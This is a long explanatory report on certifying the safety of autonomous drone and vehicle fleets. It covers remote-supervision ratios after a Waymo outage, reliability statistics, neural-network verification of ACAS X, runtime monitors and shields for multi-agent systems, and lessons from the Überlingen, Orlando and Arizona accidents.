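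Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. Much of the remedy was therefore to give the cars more authority. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they may do little after an earthquake, when gas leaks or damaged roads could lead the cars to send requests about other problems.

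### What regulators did about remote help

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no issues requiring attention in the current rulemaking. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and exercises with local agencies to test them. KQED reported that a separate state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds.

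The commission's staff have also asked about passengers. Waymo responded in May with its procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026). The city's main complaint, however, was about emergency vehicles stuck behind the cars.

U.S. Senator Markey's office (2026) sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. Its March report found wide differences in workers' qualifications and response times. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote help.

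### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight can also use the pilots' argument about responsibility. Suppose two drones in a fleet of 20 are five seconds from colliding while their supervisor is helping a third. The supervisor has an override button but no realistic chance to use it. After the crash, the company can point out that a person was in charge. Having a supervisor has then given the company someone to blame without adding any control, which ECA and IFALPA say should not happen.

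The FAA's proposal to move legal responsibility to the company answers part of this criticism, because the company chooses the ratio and can hire more people. But the coordinator would still have a duty to intervene, and an investigator could ask why the coordinator did not intervene.

The pilots' groups could reply that the company should fly fewer drones per person until supervisors have real control. That position is consistent, but it works only for decisions that take minutes. Even a supervisor with one drone would struggle to notice a conflict, understand it and act within five seconds. For decisions that fast, the company has to choose between trusting software and flying the drones farther apart.

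A supervisor can have real authority over slower decisions, such as closing an area, stopping take-offs or ordering the fleet to land. Each decision covers all 20 drones, so it does not create a queue. The software must be able to carry out the order safely, since 20 drones landing at once may compete for the same sites.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Waymo's ordinary operations suggest that a high ratio of vehicles to people can work when vehicles seldom need help. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even without breaks, the workers would have had less than two minutes per ride, so they cannot have been supervising every trip closely and were instead responding to exceptions.

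The same ratio looks much worse in a surge. If 829 cars had called at once, and 70 workers had no other calls and spent one minute on each, the last car would have waited 11 minutes. This is only a rough guide to the night of the power cut, because staffing may have differed in December and the cars did not all call at once.

A waiting car can stand still without using much energy, but a hovering drone drains its battery. Waymo's ratio is therefore a poor guide for drones, and one evening's problems at one company aren't enough to derive a better one. They do support setting the limit by the largest surge a company can foresee and the time its vehicles can safely wait, rather than by average workload. A regulator could check that limit in a drill by having every drone in a simulated fleet request help at once and timing how long the last one waits.

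## What can be verified before flight

A supervisor with five seconds to act can't make up for a bad policy, so a regulator needs to know as much as possible about the policy before the fleet takes off. A developer can test the policy, apply statistical theory to the results, or prove mathematically what the network will do. Proponents of these approaches disagree about how much anyone can know before takeoff, and engineers who build runtime monitors assume it may not be enough.

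### Hours flown without a failure

Suppose that failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−*λn*)

If *λ* equals 3/*n*, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, so *n* failure-free hours give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, the limit applied earlier to simulated encounters. The table shows how long two fleets would need if each drone flew 10 hours a day.

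| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | 20 drones | 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 years | 1 month |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 411 years | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 41,000 years | 820 years |

A single failure raises the second requirement from 30 million hours to about 47 million. If the company retrains the policy every month and has to restart the count each time, even the larger fleet can never meet any requirement beyond the one in the first row.

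Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic argument of this kind in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

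Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program with a steady downward trend, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. The other is to run several separately written programs and vote on their outputs. In an experiment they cite, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

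Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free record says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours will last another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The 20 drones would fly 73,000 hours in a year. If none failed, the observer should give even odds on another 73,000 hours without a failure, but less than a 1 percent chance of reaching 10 million more. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, but the same kind of reasoning applies to the process. If a method has produced ten good products out of ten, the chance that it fails on the next is still about one in 12. No product has yet been certified under EASA's learning assurance, so it cannot justify much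 more confidence.

### What simulation adds

At the pace of the Dallas simulation, one graphics card simulates nearly 1,000 flight hours per hour of computing, so a hundred cards would take about two weeks to simulate 30 million flight hours.

Butler and Finelli doubted that testing faster than real time could make the argument work, because real-time systems tend to use most of their computer's capacity and testers must work out whether each answer was right. Both objections are weaker for a small separation network, because it needs only a tiny fraction of the three seconds it has to choose each command, and a program can detect simulated collisions automatically.

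The main difficulty is that the simulator differs from real traffic. Suppose one real flight hour in 100,000 includes something the simulator leaves out, such as a burst of false satellite positions, and 1 percent of those hours end in a collision. That alone causes one collision in 10 million hours, which is the most the target allows, and more simulated hours would never reveal it.

Test flights can help because they only have to measure how often the unusual situation occurs. A fleet of 1,000 drones could show within a month that it occurs less than once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can then add the situation to the simulator and estimate how often it leads to a collision. This takes far less flying than waiting for collisions, but it works only for situations that somebody has thought of or that appear in the flight records.

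Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results predict reliability only if the mix of situations tested is statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

### Generalisation bounds

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to set a numerical failure target for learned components, on top of the assurance level that conventional software has to meet. His example is a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. A missed warning counts as a minor failure, but the learned detector's share of the target is still only two failures in 10,000 flights.

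To show this, a developer has to estimate the network's error on situations it has never met. As Pai notes, nobody can calculate that error exactly, but theory can give an upper limit that holds with a stated probability. Such a limit is called a generalisation bound. One of the simplest is:

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln *K* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent examples, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *K* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. *K* matters because the more networks are possible, the more likely training is to produce one that fits the examples by luck.

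A small network with three inputs, three layers of 100 neurons and five outputs has 21,105 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, *K* is 2 to the power of 675,360. With a million training examples and a *δ* of 5 percent, the square root comes to 48 percentage points. The bound therefore does not rule out that a network that made no mistakes in training will be wrong almost half the time. Reducing the square root to one percentage point would require 2.3 billion examples.

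The bound is much tighter if the developer freezes the network before measuring its error on a million fresh examples. *K* is then 1, and the term falls to 0.12 percentage points. If the network makes no mistakes on those examples, the 3/*n* rule lowers the bound further, to 0.0003 percent. The most useful bound therefore comes from ordinary testing on held-out data and shares the limitations of such testing.

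Researchers have developed tighter bounds than this one for training data, and a two-year European project tested some of them on aviation problems. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes the project, which was carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the work and EASA managed it. The team used networks that transcribe controllers' speech, find damage on aircraft and reproduce collision-avoidance advice.

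The bounds were precise enough to give some confidence that test performance would persist for moderately sized networks, but were inconclusive for deep ones. The MLEAP Consortium also found that how each bound behaved depended on the network's design, and warned that some measures behind the bounds can be misleading. It recommends adding simulation, other statistical tests and error analysis, because an accuracy of 95 percent does not show where the errors occur. EASA (2024) said that the findings would support its rulemaking on AI.

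A separation network can be small enough for a useful generalization bound, but a fleet provides fewer independent examples than the number of drones suggests. The drones in one simulated run affect one another, so 2,500 runs with 20 drones each count as 2,500 examples rather than 50,000. The bound also assumes that future situations come from the same mix as the examples, and a competitor's update can change that mix.

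### The ACAS X tables

A proof can cover every situation in a stated range, including those no one has tested. But it needs a precise statement of correct behaviour, which learned separation usually lacks. For collision avoidance, the tables behind ACAS X provide such a statement.

ACAS X represents an encounter by variables such as the distance and direction to the intruder, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice to the pilot. Its designers divided each variable into steps to form a grid. A computer then filled a table with a score for every possible piece of advice at each grid point, taking into account how the encounter might develop. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and issues the advice with the highest score.

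*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, explains why researchers wanted to replace the table with networks. The raw scores fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the table for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, and one current flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Networks trained to reproduce the scores need only a few megabytes, but they make mistakes, and one wrong answer could turn an aircraft toward the intruder.

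### What Reluplex proved

Many of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each neuron therefore has two cases. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

Reluplex, a program that researchers at Stanford published in 2017, checks whether a neural network has a property the user specifies, for example that it never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching head-on. The program treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that breaks the property. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, which avoids most of the work of checking every combination. If it finds such an input, engineers have a concrete fault to fix. If the search finishes without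 finding one, the property holds for every input in the range being checked.

According to Christensen and colleagues, Reluplex was the first solver of its type designed for deep networks, and its developers applied it to ten avoidance properties of early ACAS Xu networks. This showed that engineers can prove useful facts about small networks. But computing time can grow exponentially with network size, and a 2023 comparison of verification tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

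Proving ten properties also leaves most of the network's advice unchecked. For example, checking the Boeing network described earlier only against intruders flying in the same direction would have missed its fault with oncoming ones.

Other researchers have extended such proofs from single decisions to whole encounters. Christensen and colleagues cite 2019 work that analysed the network's advice and the aircraft's motion together and proved avoidance properties for simplified versions of ACAS X. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace demonstrated formal methods outside collision avoidance, on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. However, the MLEAP Consortium found that most of the robustness and stability properties engineers can prove today are local, meaning they hold near particular inputs.

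### Safety Nets: a network plus a table of its errors

Christensen and colleagues wanted a network's advice to match the table at every grid point. Their method, called a Safety Net, stores corrections for the network's errors.

The developer trains the network on the whole table, then runs it at every grid point and compares its advice with the table's. Where the two differ, the developer stores the original table's advice in a second, smaller correction table. In flight, the software uses the correction table's advice if the current situation is listed there, and otherwise runs the network.

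A Safety Net has no held-out test set because every valid input is already in the table, so overfitting is desirable. In its guidance, EASA asks for a quantified generalisation bound but accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. A Safety Net avoids this problem because its error on the grid is exactly zero.

The study built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

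| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

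The networks represented at least 97 percent of the data in both systems. The correction tables hold roughly 7,500 entries for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS, and training took 77 and 269 hours respectively. ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, and the answers come thousands of times faster than that.

Christensen and colleagues also compared network designs and found that three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best, and that ReLUs did better than two newer alternatives. These choices affect only the system's size. A worse network needs a larger correction table, but the combined system still matches the original at every grid point.

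The reductions in size are less convincing than the guarantee. The study compares its totals with the 4 gibibytes that a full ACAS X table would need, which makes HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. But the tables it compressed are much smaller than the full ACAS X table. Plain lists with one byte of advice per grid point would give identical answers and take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the study's totals. A more compact format for the corrections could reduce the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB, which is less than the plain list would take.

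It is unclear whether the method would fit on an aircraft at full scale. Covering the whole ACAS Xu standard would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network. With 40 networks and the same share of errors, the correction tables would hold about 170 million entries, or more than 2 gigabytes even in the compact format. The networks would have to make far fewer errors, or the grid be coarser. Christensen and colleagues say that a production version would be considerably larger, and present their results as a demonstration of the method.

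### Between the grid points and beyond the table

A real intruder is almost never exactly on a grid point. The Safety Net rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original systems blend the scores of neighbouring points. HCAS divides direction into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 120 metres sideways at a distance of 1,500 metres. The guarantee does not show that the advice for the rounded position is safe for the real one.

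An earlier version of the method, from 2021, came closer to solving this. Its developers divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used proof tools, including Reluplex, to check the network throughout each box. They put the boxes they could not confirm into the correction table. These checks cover the space between grid points, but the developers ran them for only one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to future work.

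A perfect copy of the table also reproduces any mistakes in it, such as an assumption that intruders turn more gently than they really do. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about proofs in general, which apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings and cannot show that the description fits the real world. Engineers can test the table's advice in simulated and real encounters, but then they are relying on testing again.

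The simplified model, HCAS, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 61 metres per second) and ignores height. It includes only one intruder and assumes no coordination with it. Adding a second intruder on the same grid would increase the number of grid points from 53,792 to 2.9 billion, before allowing for different speeds.

The Dallas drones learned from scratch, so a Safety Net would have no table to compare their network with. The developer could build a table from the network's own commands, but the comparison would only check the network against itself. Properties are more promising because a developer can write one, such as "never speed up when the drone ahead is within 150 metres and slower", without knowing the best command.

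### What a developer can claim about a fleet

Suppose the company with 20 delivery drones has frozen its policy and wants to use all of these methods. The table lists roughly the strongest claims each method could support today.

| Method | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Test flights | After a year without one, near-collisions happen less than once in 24,000 flight hours | The policy, routes and surrounding traffic stay the same |
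| Simulation | Collisions happen less than once in 10 million simulated hours | The simulator includes the situations that cause real collisions |
| Generalisation bound | The average error in new situations is close to the error in tests | New situations come from the same mix, and the network is fairly small |
| Proof of a property | A drone never speeds up toward a slower one just ahead | The drone's measurements are accurate enough, and the network is small enough to check |
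| Safety Net | The drone's avoidance advice for one intruder matches a trusted table at every grid point | A trusted table exists, and rounding does no harm |

Each claim also depends on how well the company has described the conditions in which its drones will fly. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), a separate German Aerospace Center paper, reports that such descriptions are often incomplete for complex systems. It proposes deriving them from recorded data instead of relying only on experts. This could reveal combinations of conditions that experts missed, but only if those combinations appear in the data.

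Together, the claims don't demonstrate a rate of one collision in 10 million real flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either does alone, though not dramatically more. But if a proof rules out the worst mistakes between two drones, the company can concentrate its simulations on groups of three or more. It can also apply the proof methods to the monitor and the braking software. Evidence about how the learned fleet behaves as a whole would still come mainly from simulation before the first flight.

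## Whether safe vehicles make a safe fleet

Since nobody can test every combination of drones, a regulator might prefer to certify each vehicle separately and treat a fleet of safe vehicles as safe. Aviation mostly works this way, and authorities approve a new airliner without testing it alongside every other type of aircraft. Butler and colleagues object that drones acting together can fail in ways that nobody could predict by studying one of them.

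Two drones are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose they fly straight at each other at 20 metres per second, and each can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Each needs 50 metres to stop. If their monitors check every half second, the drones also get 20 metres closer between checks. With a margin of 15 metres, the monitors must trip at a distance of:

50 + 50 + 20 + 15 = 135 metres

If both drones brake, they stop and hover at least 15 metres apart. If one drone's monitor has failed and only the other drone brakes, they collide about four seconds later at a closing speed of 23 metres per second. Having the working monitor trip earlier would not help, because the drone that stopped would still be hovering in the other's path when it arrived. A drone that can stop in time will avoid a crane by braking and hovering, but it will avoid another drone this way only if that drone stops too.

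The drone could sidestep instead. Moving 15 metres sideways at the same acceleration takes about 2.7 seconds, during which the drones get 110 metres closer, so a monitor that trips at 130 metres leaves just enough time. One drone can then prevent the collision alone if the other holds its course. If both sidestep to the north, they are still on a collision course. Either recovery therefore depends on an assumption about the other drone that an inspector can't check by examining one drone alone.

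### Giving each neighbour half the work

One solution is to make every vehicle follow the same rule for avoiding its neighbours. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each vehicle its own monitor and trusted controller, and divides the work of avoiding a collision equally between the two vehicles in each pair.

Two vehicles are in a recoverable state if full braking by both would keep them far enough apart:

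distance − (closing speed)² / 4*a* ≥ minimum distance

Here *a* is each vehicle's maximum braking deceleration. For the two drones, the middle term is 40² / 16, or 100 metres, which is the 50 + 50 in the earlier sum.

From this, engineers derive a barrier condition on the pair's combined commands. Suppose the condition at some moment is that the two drones' braking must add up to at least 6 metres per second squared. If the drones can't exchange plans, they can't coordinate how hard each one brakes, so each trusted controller must provide at least half, or 3. This guarantees the condition, but it also rules out some safe combinations, such as one drone braking at 4 and the other at 2.

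Each monitor applies the single-vehicle switching rule to the pair, allowing for the worst commands either vehicle could execute before the next check. It returns control to the untrusted controller only when the pair would remain recoverable for several checks, which prevents rapid switching. Vehicles switch independently, so an untrusted controller may fly one drone while the trusted controller flies its neighbour.

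Mehmood and colleagues prove that the group stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every vehicle uses this design. The table compares the theorem's assumptions with ordinary delivery traffic.

| Assumption | Delivery drones over a suburb |
|---|---|
| Every vehicle uses the same monitor and trusted controller | A competitor's drone may use another design, and a hobbyist's may have neither |
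| Every vehicle moves and brakes in the same way | Designs and payloads differ |
| Each vehicle measures its neighbours' positions and speeds accurately | Measurements contain errors and arrive late |
| All vehicles check at the same instant | Clocks differ, though Mehmood and colleagues say they can relax this assumption |
| Each vehicle always has a command that satisfies its conditions for all neighbours at once | Two neighbours may require opposite manoeuvres |

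Three simulations tested the design. In the first, 15 robots formed a flock by following a simple hand-written rule. Without the monitors, robots repeatedly came too close to each other until the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the monitors, none did, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The trusted controller was in charge only 2.5 percent of the time on average. In the second simulation, four ground rovers kept their distance throughout, even though their waypoints put them on collision courses. In the third, the design kept voltages in a small electricity grid within limits.

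These results show that the safeguards can leave normal operation mostly undisturbed. They are less informative about learned fleets, because none of the untrusted controllers was a trained network. The grid case also did little to test shared responsibility, because each node only had to keep its own voltage within limits.

### Checking everyone's plan together

The distributed design still needs a trusted controller that engineers have verified in advance. That is hard to build for a large group of aircraft that cannot stop. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking a complete escape plan during operation. At each step:

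1. The untrusted controller proposes the next command for every vehicle.
2. A backup planner, which may also contain mistakes, adds further commands that should bring the vehicles to a situation they can stay in safely.
3. A trusted module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the vehicles remain safe during it and afterwards.
4. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the vehicles continue with the last sequence that the module accepted.

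The group therefore always has a plan that has passed the check. For aircraft, a safe ending might be flying in circles that don't intersect or flying straight on diverging paths.

In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but all the robots still arrived. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

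The second study used simulated F-16s crossing a circle in the same way, with compressed ACAS Xu networks as the backup planner. ACAS Xu advises one aircraft about one intruder, so each aircraft ran a copy of it for every other aircraft and followed the advice about the closest one. Mehmood and colleagues required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
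|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the networks meant to prevent collisions led to a near miss. With four, they worked but forced much larger detours than necessary. With 15, the checked system sent the aircraft around something like a roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed.

This is stronger evidence for learned components than the flocking test, because the networks made real mistakes and the architecture contained them. But a half-foot margin is meaningful only if the simulation is almost perfect. The check may also be too slow for large groups if it simulates the aircraft one after another. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds, while the system made a new decision every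 two seconds. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would solve this, and a late check is safe anyway because the vehicles keep following the stored plan.

The larger obstacle for rival companies is that the trusted module needs a model and a plan for every aircraft nearby. A drone traffic service already compares everyone's reserved airspace before take-off. Black-Box Simplex would require a similar comparison every few seconds, and a drone that did not participate could invalidate the result.

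### Promises that depend on one another

Another kind of protection is a shield, a list computed in advance of the actions that are safe in each situation. The learned policy may choose only from that list. Computing one shield for a whole fleet quickly becomes impractical, so researchers try to give each vehicle its own.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses a line of ten cars to show why shielding each vehicle separately can fail. Each car must stay more than zero and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. A shield for a car in the middle cannot guarantee this on its own, because the car behind might hit it. In the paper's model, a crash stops both cars, and the car that was hit can no longer control its distance from the car ahead.

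A shield is possible if the designer can assume that the car behind never causes a crash. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption to guarantee that the car never causes a crash. The shield of the car ahead relies on that guarantee and provides its own, and so on up the line. In two case studies, this method cut the computing time from hours to seconds, and the vehicles didn't need to communicate while driving.

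The method works only if the assumptions are not circular. At a crossing, for example, a northbound drone and an eastbound drone may each rely on the other to wait. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) deals with such loops by checking all the promises together as one contract.

Their simplest example has two agents that each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. At the crossing, each drone can wait or go, and they collide only if both go. A shield that must be safe whatever the neighbour does can permit only waiting, so neither drone ever crosses. If the contract requires the eastbound drone to wait, the northbound drone's shield can let it cross. During training, the drones choose among contracts that a program has already proved safe and learn which one earns the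 highest reward for the team.

This suits a single company's fleet, but two competitors have no team reward to maximise, and a contract that always makes one company's drones wait would cost that company money. Somebody outside both companies would have to choose the contract.

### When a third aircraft arrives

Three aircraft may be unable to stay safely separated even when each pair could do so on its own. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, simulated air taxis that cannot stop in mid-air and turn only slowly. In one example with three air taxis, each pair was in a state from which it could avoid a collision. All three tried to stay clear but still lost the required separation, because the turn that would have avoided one neighbour led toward the other. Control engineers call this a leaky corner.

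Choi and colleagues point out that existing collision-avoidance systems also rely on at most two aircraft being in conflict at once. Strategic deconfliction, at the planning stage, normally keeps a third aircraft away, so a regulator who certifies the avoidance system separately is also relying on that planning.

Nobody has an efficient way to calculate all the leaky corners, but a cautious rule can avoid them. The rule is that an aircraft never has more than one neighbour within a certain range, so that it can cooperate with that neighbour while the others stay clear. The range was 4,600 feet for a required separation of 2,200 feet. The rule covers only conflicts between an aircraft and its neighbours, and doesn't guarantee that the neighbours' manoeuvres won't conflict with one another. Choi and colleagues therefore used it to train a policy, which lost reward when several aircraft came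 within the range, and left the most urgent pair to a conventional filter.

The method was tested in simulated rush-hour traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area. When eight air taxis merged into one corridor, near-collisions took up 0.021 percent of the recorded time, compared with 0.055 percent for a policy trained without any safety measures. Average travel time also fell from 676 to 451 seconds. When 16 air taxis crossed at an intersection, the method again saved time, but the near-collision figures for the two policies were almost the same, at 0.056 and 0.058 percent.

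A filter that considers every pair at once might find a safe maneuver more often, but it has more to compute, since three drones form three pairs and 20 form 190. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) used such a filter only during training and taught the policy to imitate it, including in artificial near-collisions that the filter would normally have prevented. After training, each drone flew without the filter, using only what it could sense nearby.

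Their policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs with one or three drones, which puts the collision rate below about one in 600 runs with 95 percent confidence. They then tested a policy trained with three drones in larger groups, and it had no collisions with up to eight. With random starting points and destinations, fewer than 1 percent of runs had a collision in groups of up to 16, and 3.3 percent did in groups of 20. Collisions became more common even though the vehicles and software stayed the same, so a certificate based on groups of three would have been little evidence of safety in groups of 20.

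In the same study, a policy trained by a common method with the filter on collided in 98 percent of runs after the filter was removed. The filter had corrected the policy's dangerous commands, so training never exposed the policy to their consequences. A fleet trained with a monitor may therefore depend on that monitor far more than the fleet's safety record suggests.

Gadipudi and colleagues also flew up to five small research drones indoors without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. However, a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, and every drone used the same policy.

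### What the guarantees leave out

Suppose four drones reach a crossing from four directions, and each gives way to the drone on its right. All four hover in deadlock, though none breaks a rule about keeping its distance. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues can specify that drones never collide, but their logic can't express the requirement that every drone eventually gets across. A tie-breaker, such as letting the drone with the lowest registration number go first, would resolve this case, but a developer would still have to show that the fleet can't get stuck in some other way. The delay becomes a safety problem once batteries run low.

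**Lost and late messages.** If the two drones get each other's positions by radio, every second of delay puts them 40 metres closer than their data shows. Butler and colleagues set a 2028 goal for at least 20 drones from several organisations to coordinate despite five-second blackouts and the loss of half their messages. To allow for such a blackout, the two drones would have to start braking when they are 335 metres apart instead of 135, so far fewer could share a route. Lost messages disrupt agreements even more than position reports. If one drone offers to wait and the reply gets lost, it can't confirm that the other received the offer. More messages reduce this uncertainty but never remove it, so drones need a default that is safe without an agreement.

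**Many vehicles falling back at once.** Suppose each of 20 drones carries enough reserve to hover for five minutes before landing, which is plenty for a drone landing alone. A storm then sends all 20 to four landing pads, and each landing occupies a pad for two minutes. Twelve start landing in time, and the other eight run out of power. This resembles a surge in calls for human help, except that the shortage is of landing pads. Butler and colleagues describe a milder version, in which drones that all return at the same battery level compete for chargers and the delays spread through the fleet.

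Policies that never trained together can fail when their drones meet. Two companies' recovery functions might each make a drone climb 30 metres, which works if the other aircraft holds its height. If both drones climb, they are still on a collision course 30 metres higher. In the Dallas simulation, most of the learned fleets' remaining near-collisions were between drones from different companies, even though each pairing had trained in the same airspace.

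Suppose two drones are on a collision course and either can prevent the collision by sidestepping, but each drone's sidestep fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both drones fail about once in 100 million encounters. But if one failure in 20 has a common cause that disables both drones, such as a false satellite signal, both fail about once in 200,000 encounters, which is 500 times as often. If the drones can only brake, and braking fails as often as sidestepping, a failure in either drone causes a collision, which happens about once in 5,000 encounters.

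A developer can measure how often one drone's recovery fails by testing that drone alone. Measuring how many failures two drones share requires testing them together under the same conditions, ideally with drones from different companies. Certifying vehicles one at a time would not reveal this overlap.

### Three accidents

None of the following accidents appears to have involved learned coordination, but each shows a failure that an inspection of one vehicle could easily miss.

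On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154M collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, according to the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004). Both aircraft carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and the two units coordinated correctly, advising the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

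An air traffic controller had already told the Tupolev's crew to descend. According to the aviation journalist Learmount, they were descending when TCAS issued a command to climb, and seven seconds later the controller repeated the instruction to descend, which may have confirmed their decision to continue descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators faulted both the Tupolev's pilots and air traffic control.

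The BFU report of May 2004 concluded that TCAS "only makes sense if worldwide all crews rely on the system". The Boeing's collision avoidance system worked as intended and its crew followed the advice, but their safety depended on the crew of the other aircraft doing the same. Software would not hesitate as a crew might, but a drone fleet could also face conflicting instructions. A supervisor or a traffic service might order a drone to descend after its own system has coordinated a climb with a neighbouring drone. All companies would need the same rule about which instruction takes priority. For airliners, FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives TCAS advice priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

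On 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and fell during a light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* summarises the preliminary findings. The operator never sent the drones a file with the final flight data, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. The pilot noticed that the drones did not launch uniformly, and the drones began colliding when they changed formation. The rotation also put the geofence, the boundary the drones must not cross, too close to the crowd.

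A rotation of 7 degrees shifts a drone that is 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. If every drone is rotated in the same way, the distances between them don't change, so the rotation explains the danger to the crowd better than it explains the collisions. The preliminary report did not settle the cause, but the boundary meant to contain the flight plan shared an error with it. A drone could therefore have passed every individual test, followed its path and stayed inside its boundary, and still have flown too close to people.

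In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Arizona. If two drones' failures to avoid an obstacle were independent, a second collision with the same crane would be extremely unlikely. It becomes much more likely if both drones use the same map, sensors and software, because whatever makes one miss the crane may make the other miss it too. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup a few minutes apart in 2023 for a similar reason.

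After the first drone hit the crane, the second still flew into it. A fleet can use one drone's accident to warn the others, but only if the warning arrives in time. A drone flying 1 kilometre behind another at 20 metres per second reaches the same place 50 seconds later. A regulator who examines only one drone would have no reason to ask how quickly the company can close a route.

### Who certifies the fleet

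The approval given to an operator comes closest to covering one company's whole fleet. When the FAA reviews a larger company's operation under the proposed Part 108, it could ask for tests of deadlock, simultaneous landings and route closures, though its fact sheet on the proposal doesn't list such tests.

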